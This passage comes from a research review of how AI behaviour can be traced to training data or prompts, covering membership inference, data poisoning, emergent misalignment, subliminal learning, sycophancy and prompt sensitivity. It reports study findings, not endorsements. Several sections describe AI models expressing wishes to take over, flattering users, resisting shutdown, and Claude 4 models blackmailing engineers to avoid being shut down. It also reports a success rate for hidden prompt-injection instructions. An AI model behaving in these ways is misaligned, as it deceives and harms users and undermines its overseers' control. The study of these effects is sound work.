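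Cooper, who also worked on both book studies above, wrote the note to dispute a more dramatic result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books, tested them on 81 others, and reported coverage as high as 85 to 90% of a book. But this measure counts any match of five consecutive words. The researchers generated 100 texts for each excerpt and compared each one with the entire book, so they searched for matches in roughly a hundred times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which often shared phrases with the original. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more, but Cooper argues that the summaries could still leak the text.

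Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning can expose a great deal of memorised text. Cooper objects to the coverage figure, and the objection seems strong because the study has no control. Running the same procedure on a novel the models cannot have seen would show how much coverage five-word matches produce by themselves. Cooper went public after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in copyright cases.

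### Testing for membership

A model may predict a text slightly better after training on it, even when it can't recite it. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique as a privacy attack on classifiers. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, where the mere fact that someone is in the data can be sensitive.

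For the gardening page, a basic test would go as follows:

1. Compute the model's loss on the page, which is its average prediction error per token.
2. Compute its loss on comparable pages that were not in the training data. Without them, a low loss might only mean that the page is simple and repetitive.
3. Set a threshold so low that only 1% of the comparison pages fall below it. This 1% is the false-positive rate.
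4. Call the page a member of the training data if its loss is below the threshold.

Stronger tests also use a reference model that did not train on the page:

score = loss under the reference model − loss under the model being tested

A page that is easy for every model has a low loss under both, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of difficulty.

Many outsiders cannot take even the first step, computing a loss, because it requires grey-box access to the model's token probabilities. Yang, Li and colleagues note in *Detecting Training Data For Large Language Models* that commercial models such as ChatGPT do not provide these probabilities.

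The false-positive rate is also easy to misread. Suppose 500 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate detects 3.8% of those 500. It correctly flags 19 documents and wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500, so only one in six flagged documents was in the training data.

### The comparison set

The 1% in step 3 holds only if the comparison pages differ from the disputed page in nothing except whether they were in the training data. Researchers have often used texts from after a model's training cutoff as the comparison, but newer texts also differ in subject and vocabulary. On several published benchmarks of this kind, simple classifiers that never used the model did better than the best reported attacks. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that measuring how often a test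 falsely accuses a developer would require trying it on models that the developer had trained in the same way without the disputed text. An outsider has no such models and cannot afford to train them.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, except for a small set of substitutions. For these, they prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty. They randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data and left the other out. They used the officially released model as the reference.

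Across the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, that single exposure raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that the planned test, at a false-positive rate of 1%, detected only 3.8% of members, the figure used in the example above. A refined score detected 8.8%. Methods without a reference model detected at most 1.6%, and random guessing would detect 1%.

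In the same experiment, scientific papers left out of the training data also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on similar papers. This gain was almost twice as large as the additional gain from including a paper. A scientist who chose a poor comparison set, such as text from another field, could therefore find what looked like strong evidence that the model had trained on her paper, even if the developer had never used it.

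Detection is easier when a document appears repeatedly in the training data or when many documents are tested together. The test caught 79% of the papers that the researchers inserted eight times, though this figure is rough because it is based on only about a hundred pairs. For a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That number rose to 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier checkpoint of the model, which an outsider could realistically have. A publisher with a large archive is therefore much better placed to detect use of its data than a patient with one record. The publisher still needs matching documents that it knows were not in the training data, and a larger collection does not correct for choosing them badly.

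These were favourable conditions, since no outsider has a reference model so close to the original. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. They measured success by the chance that a random member (a text used in training) scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Under ordinary training conditions, this chance stayed below 0.7. For many texts, the attack's result could change with the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently called members, 287 were not.

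None of the 713 texts correctly identified as training data was practical to extract. Even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore be trained on a text, and carry a statistical trace of it, without ever reproducing it in practice.

### The right text from another source

Tests can also wrongly identify a text as training data because the web is full of copies. A news agency's story may appear on dozens of sites with small changes, and a model trained on one version will also predict the others easily. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles, randomly including or leaving out particular texts. They set the test's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on models that had seen neither the article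 nor any near-copy. When they left out the article but included near-copies, the test wrongly identified the article as training data in 99.7% of cases.

Removing duplicates did not solve this. After the team deleted texts above a chosen level of similarity and retrained the model, the less similar variants that remained still produced false-positive rates above 90%, instead of the intended 5%. Paraphrases in different words raised the rate only to 10%, so the test responds mainly to shared wording. Fine-tuning probably leaves a stronger trace than one appearance in pretraining, and the exact figures may not hold for large models. The test was very good at the easier task of detecting that the model had trained on some version of the article.

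A model can reproduce a passage verbatim without having been trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted every stretch of text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed about 1%.

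The explanation is mostly mundane. For every surviving passage that the team looked up in the original training data, they found near-copies that the filter had missed. After the strictest filtering, the remaining passages were largely predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, and many of the memorised documents it found were software licences and other boilerplate. The completions in the original experiment were also only 25 tokens long. The result therefore does little to weaken the evidence from book passages of several thousand words. It does show that a model can complete a passage that an exact search of its training data would not find.

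A dishonest developer could exploit this. The same team garbled a new article so that no version shared a long run of tokens with the original, then fine-tuned models on the garbled versions. Some of the models completed the original almost perfectly.

### Claims that outputs can support

A novelist who gets a model to produce a long, distinctive passage of her book can claim that the text is stored in the model, provided that neither her prompt nor a web search supplied it. But she cannot tell from the output which copy the passage came from. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Phi 4, which its developers did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama, and the model had probably learned them elsewhere. Any copy of the novelist's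 own words may be enough for a copyright claim, but the output does not prove that the company took her book from a particular pirate library.

No output can support the claim that a developer never used a text. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, yet the model reproduces hardly any of it. A low extraction rate can also result from the method used. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

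The patient is in the worst position to tell whether a model was trained on her record. It may have appeared only once in the training data, and she is unlikely to have a suitable reference model or a set of similar records that she knows the developer did not use.

People can get better evidence by planting specially designed "canary" text in a work before publication, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Suppose an author picks one of a million random strings and hides it in her work. If the model later finds this string easier to predict than all the others, the odds of that happening by chance are one in a million, because she chose the string at random and the unused ones are otherwise equivalent. But the string has to get past the developer's filters, and it probably has to appear many times. The method also does not work for anything already published.

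A regulator who can obtain the training data could search it instead of running any of these tests. Someone would still have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same, and the retraining experiments show that the result depends heavily on that choice.

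## Can a model's behaviour be predicted by inspecting its training data?

A regulator who has the complete training data can search it for a disputed text, and might also be able to predict from it how the model will behave before anyone uses the model. In the notation for training, this means working out something about A(D, s) from D alone, without running A. This is sometimes easy. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages that recommend using a banana to ripen green tomatoes will probably recommend the same. Prediction is harder when training changes a model's behaviour on subjects that the data never mention.

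### Insecure code

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of exchanges in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security hole. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Its frequency depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

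*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that, in the original study, the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A commentary, *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, explains the second result by apparent intent. An assistant that writes security holes for a lesson does not look malicious, but one that slips them in unasked does, so the model may learn malice along with the code.

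An inspector couldn't tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one by scanning for security holes, because both contain them. The datasets differ in the request, and nobody knew before the experiment that the request mattered so much.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and ran everything twice with different random choices. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 continued that opening with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

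GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs. Insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's average score by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen3-235B's by about one point in each. Three more models showed the effect in only one run.

The outcome also depended on how long the training lasted. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, but it did not become more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart until later. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the effect by stopping early. This finding is less useful to someone who has only the dataset, because the dataset doesn't record which model the developer will train on it or for how many steps.

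### Numbers that carry a preference

In the insecure-code experiment, a careful reader could at least have found something wrong with the data. Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

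1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

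The effect is strongest when teacher and student are the same model, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have moved by a small amount Δ, which gives it the preference. For any text, let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output on that text then differs from the student's by roughly g·Δ (multiply matching entries and add up). Training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student's weights by

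step = η (g·Δ) g

and the part of this step that points in the direction of Δ is proportional to

step·Δ = η (g·Δ)²

Because a square is never negative, imitating the teacher never moves the student against Δ, whatever the text is about, and usually moves it along Δ, towards the preference. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different gradient, and the same product can be positive, negative or close to zero, so imitation doesn't consistently move it towards the preference.

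The algebra assumes small changes and a teacher with altered weights, but the teacher in the four steps above has only been given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a looser account that covers this case. On this account, the teacher's love of cats has to change its choice of numbers in some arbitrary way, and the student can pick up that preference from the numbers only if its internal structure links them to cats in the same way as the teacher's.

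Later experiments mostly fit this account, though they showed that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They gave teacher models a favourite animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every student in a control group trained on numbers from unaltered models.

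| What teacher and student have in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

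Every row is above chance, but there is a steep drop after the first. Other teams found the same steep drop in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

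Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (a common shortcut called LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the add-on cannot be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, which should worry an auditor more. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13% with no system prompt, so a tester who left it out would have seen very little of the effect.

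The effect also occurs in a model from 2026, and it can transfer a skill as well as a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to count letters and then answered 11,000 everyday instructions. Training a second copy on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to 59.8%. A control copy, trained on answers from the unaltered model, stayed at 26.6%. A Nemotron model trained on the first copy's answers did not improve.

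Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher did. The random sequences retained 40 to 92% of the transfer in their Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Some of the signal is therefore a slight excess of certain numbers. A statistician could detect this excess by comparing the teacher's numbers with the unaltered model's output, but nobody could tell from it that it stands for a bear or a cat.

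This kind of transfer should be strongest when companies train models on text from their own earlier models, as they often do. It probably matters less for data from a competitor's unrelated model, though the K2-Horizon team's trouble with "oververbosity" shows that data from other models can also pass on visible habits.

### A few documents among hundreds of millions

Inspection can miss even obviously harmful documents if they make up a tiny share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 harmful documents were enough to alter a model's behaviour, and that this number stayed nearly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens across these models, so the harmful share needed fell more than fortyfold.

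If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset holds 260 million of them, of which 250 are harmful. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. For a 95% chance, she would have to read roughly 3 million. A computer can search every document, but only if someone specifies what to look for. The result also suggests that a larger dataset does not dilute the effect of a small contamination, at least up to the sizes tested.

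### Experts asked to guess

Researchers can also produce such examples deliberately and in bulk. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to produce 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Fine-tuning a small model on any one of them makes one of eight behaviours more common, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets read like ordinary training material. One consists of everyday questions with no hint of distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

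The team showed a selection of 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. This is poor because most datasets produce several of the behaviours, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On a stricter measure, which counted only the behaviour the search had aimed for as correct, they scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, scored 86% on the lenient measure and 57% on the strict one. Much of its lead on the lenient measure came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets produce, when it missed the target.

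The test was hard by design. The search favoured datasets whose effects AI judges failed to guess, and participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each. Experts would presumably do better on an average dataset. The effects were also often small, and some vanished when the team trained on the same data again. Still, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried, which came from two model families. Unlike the results for the number sequences, this suggests that the cause often lies in the data themselves, where a better method might find it.

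### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI had far more information than any outside inspector when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, because it knew every change it had made and had tested the result. Even so, the update made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

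The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It had first said, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

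Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the evaluation results and the user response, and launched the model. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night staff were changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the old version.

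OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to the testers. It promised to add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also conceded that it "can't predict every issue" and that some would show up only in real use.

An inspector with a copy of every text in the training data would probably have missed this too. A thumbs-up is harmless in itself, and the trouble came from how much weight it had relative to the other signals. These weights are part of the training procedure, A, not the data in the usual sense. Testing the changes one at a time did not help either, because their combined effect, like that of the fifty gardening pages, need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

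### Removing a subject from the data

Training data predicts well whether a model knows a subject at all. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models lacked knowledge of these threats but performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a gap in a model's training data does not predict what the model can do with web search.

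Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes, removing either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens from the training data. Removing tokens reduced medical ability just as much, with less harm to other abilities. The effect grew with model size. An unfiltered model would have needed only one seven-thousandth of the computation to reach the same level in medicine as the largest token-filtered models.

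Filtering works where deleting one gardening page does not, because it removes the whole group of documents that teach a subject. The prediction is also much coarser. It is enough to predict that a model trained without medical documents will be bad at medicine, without predicting which answers will change or by how much.

Large-scale changes to training data can also shift a model's general behaviour in the expected direction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents about AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding more documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding more about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

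### Forecasts made before training

Researchers have begun to build tools for fine-tuning data, where the surprises above occurred. Anthropic published one of the best known, persona vectors, in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. It is the average difference between the activations when the model answers questions with the trait and without it. The method can run automatically from only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

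To screen a training example, the software compares the example's answer with the answer that the model would have given by itself:

score = (h_training − h_own) · v

Here h_training and h_own are the average activations for the two answers. A high score means that training on the example would push the model towards the trait. In the Anthropic researchers' experiments on two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training on datasets with higher average scores shifted the models' character further. The comparison with the model's own answer is important because the same example can be harmless for one model and harmful for another. For instance, a model that already flatters learns nothing new from a flattering reply.

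Two later studies also examine the model's internals before training it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) applies such a method to datasets that bias a model towards subjects such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, even though human annotators and language models had screened out every visible connection to those subjects. The method measured a much larger shift for these datasets than for normal data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. All these methods require white-box access to the model as well as the data, so a regulator who receives only the data cannot use them.

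Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted mostly by reading the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 faults, such as deception, with multiple-choice questions. A forecaster sees a description of the model, a dataset and a fault, and estimates the probability that training will make the fault clearly more common. The test set included five models, one of them Qwen3.6-27B, and about 22% of its combinations of model, dataset and fault showed an increase.

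Frontier models did little better than chance when simply asked for a prediction. The best ranked a case with an increase above a case without one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% in the study by Ye and colleagues, but on a different task. It could assume that each dataset had an effect and had to pick which one, whereas the models here had to judge whether the effect would occur and exceed a threshold.

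A more structured forecaster reached 80%. An AI auditor searches the dataset and reports anything corrupting. A simple statistical formula then combines the auditor's ratings with how often the fault arose in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The most important rating was how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour in general.

This forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a test with equal numbers of both outcomes. Suppose a regulator used it on 1,000 combinations, 220 of which would go wrong, and it was 70% accurate on both good and bad cases. It would catch 154 of the bad ones and raise 234 false alarms, so about three in five of its warnings would be wrong. That might be accurate enough for choosing which models to test first, but not for refusing a licence. Using the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real training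 dataset, produced models that did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

### Tracing a habit to its source

Developers have had more success tracing a habit to its cause after it has appeared. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. The Nerdy personality, one of several that ChatGPT offered, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. The company then compared answers to the same tasks from reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

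As mentions of goblins rose in answers using the Nerdy personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Some of the model's outputs had probably gone back into later training data, where OpenAI found many more mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

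This is a convincing diagnosis of a pattern, but it was published about five months after the first clear sign and depended on reward records that only the developer has. The case was also easy in one respect, because anyone can count mentions of goblins, while no keyword identifies sycophancy or dishonesty.

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether training had accidentally rewarded this, or whether safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. The company's researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the scenarios the model was using tools. The expectations most likely came from science fiction, though this is a conjecture.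 The researchers tested their diagnosis by changing the training data. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which supports the conjecture.

The same work shows that an inspector who expects the data most like the problem to work best can rank datasets in the wrong order. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the tests lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. A dataset of 3 million tokens in which users ask for advice on their own dilemmas did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

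Removing a suspected cause can also have side effects. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out, after release, to have made the model less honest. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* says that Anthropic left this component out of the next version, and that it had also covered robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports large gains in honesty, including a tenfold reduction in overconfidence on one test. It also reports that, before additional safeguards, malicious instructions hidden in a computer-use task succeeded in 7.1% of single attempts, up from 0.5% for Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that dropping the training probably caused the loss of robustness. The two versions differ in other ways, so confirming this would require retraining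 Opus 4.8 with the component restored.

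## How far can an output be explained by the prompt that produced it?

A prompt is much easier to experiment on than training data, because a tester can change a sentence, run the model again and compare the answers without retraining. In the notation for use, y ~ p(y | x, θ), the tester keeps θ fixed and varies x. The comparison is simplest when the same x always gives the same y, which isn't the case with most commercial systems.

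### One prompt, eighty answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so one prompt and one set of weights should give one answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

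The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The same prompt can produce different answers depending on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip may split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the rounding. These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a single different token can change the rest of the answer. Nothing from other users' prompts leaks into it. Engineers often attribute the variation to parallel processors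 finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results.

The remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows processing. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had put little effort into optimising the code.

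The results may still differ on another type of chip or another version of the software. To rerun a disputed exchange, an auditor would need the same chip and software, the complete input (including the system prompt and any web pages retrieved) and, above temperature 0, the random numbers used to pick the tokens. A developer could record all of this. The rerun would then confirm that the model gives this answer to this input, but it would not show which part of the input mattered.

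### Small changes in wording

Most people expect a reworded question to get the same answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Within each family, the researchers changed names, the order of clauses or details of a picture, but kept the logic and difficulty the same. Each model answered every question six times.

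The top five models got 96 to 98% of individual answers right. The researchers also calculated a stricter score, the probability that 16 answers, four to each version of a question, are all correct. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. One wrong answer can lower it sharply. If a model answers one version correctly five times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is one in three, so its score across all versions of that question cannot exceed a third.

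If errors were random, a success rate of 97% would give a strict score of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, is an extreme case. Its chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row (97.5%) was almost the same as its chance of answering it correctly once (97.8%). Repeating a question rarely changed whether the model answered it correctly, but rewording it sometimes did.

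Most of the other good models show a similar pattern. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually got three of the four versions right every time and failed only on the other one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. They gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that version, compared with 11 out of 324 on the other three combined. Something in that version must be responsible, but we can't tell what from the scores.

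In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or, when the researchers had changed a key condition of a well-known puzzle, solved the original version instead. In the altered puzzles, the model's training probably influenced the answer more than the prompt did.

These results overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Many of the failures also have little to do with wording. More than half of the questions include an image, and misreading the image accounts for 73% of wrong answers. On families without images, the top nine models had strict scores of 83 to 97%.

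Some of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers grade answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the labelling of the options. One common grading method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and ignores what it would write. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

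This objection is weaker against Kelly and colleagues, who also used a model as the judge, because a second model checked the answers marked wrong and classified only about 3% of them as defensible.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 300 of their questions, the choice of template determined whether the answer was correct on 27% of them, and on 48% of those from the hardest science test. The gains and losses roughly cancel out, so they have little effect on a comparison of two models' average accuracy, but they still matter for explaining why a model gave a particular wrong answer.

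### Deleting one sentence at a time

To find out which part of a prompt mattered, a tester can delete a part and measure how the probability of the output changes:

effect(u) = p(y | x, θ) − p(y | x∖u, θ)

Here x∖u is the input without part u. This is leave-one-out again, applied to the prompt instead of the training data. The tester repeats the calculation for every sentence.

Suppose a garden centre runs a chatbot whose system prompt includes the sentence "For green tomatoes, suggest a paper bag with a banana." A customer asks how to ripen green tomatoes, and the software retrieves the gardening page, which gives the same advice. The model recommends a banana. The probabilities might look like this:

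| Sentences left in the input | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only the instruction | 0.94 |
| Only the sentence from the page | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting both the instruction and the sentence on the page lowers the probability by 0.65, but deleting either one alone lowers it by only 0.01. A tester who deleted them one at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered much. The fifty gardening pages in the training data pose the same problem, but with only two sentences, four calculations cover every combination. The Shapley value gives each sentence half of the joint effect, or 0.325. The last row shows that even with neither sentence, the model would recommend a banana 30% of the time because of what it learned in training.

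The number of possible combinations of sentences to delete doubles with each sentence added to a prompt. A prompt of 20 sentences has 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, which are manageable, but more than a million combinations in all. A tester who deletes only one or two sentences at a time will miss a group of three that are each enough to produce the output, because one of the three always remains.

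Deleting a sentence can also make the prompt read oddly, and the model may react to the gap as well as to the missing information. A chain of thought adds another difficulty. If the tester deletes a sentence but keeps the original reasoning, which may already mention the banana, the answer will hardly change. If she has the model generate new reasoning, she has to average over many runs, because the reasoning differs each time.

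Outsiders often cannot get the probabilities. According to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), OpenAI is the only laboratory that still returns them for its newest models, and only with reasoning switched off. Google does not return them for any Gemini generation after 2.5. Without them, a tester has to count how often "banana" appears in repeated answers. A fall from 0.95 to 0.30 would be obvious after a few dozen runs. Measuring a fall from 0.95 to 0.94 with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 4,200 runs with the sentence and 4,200 without it.

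### The instructions behind Grok's posts

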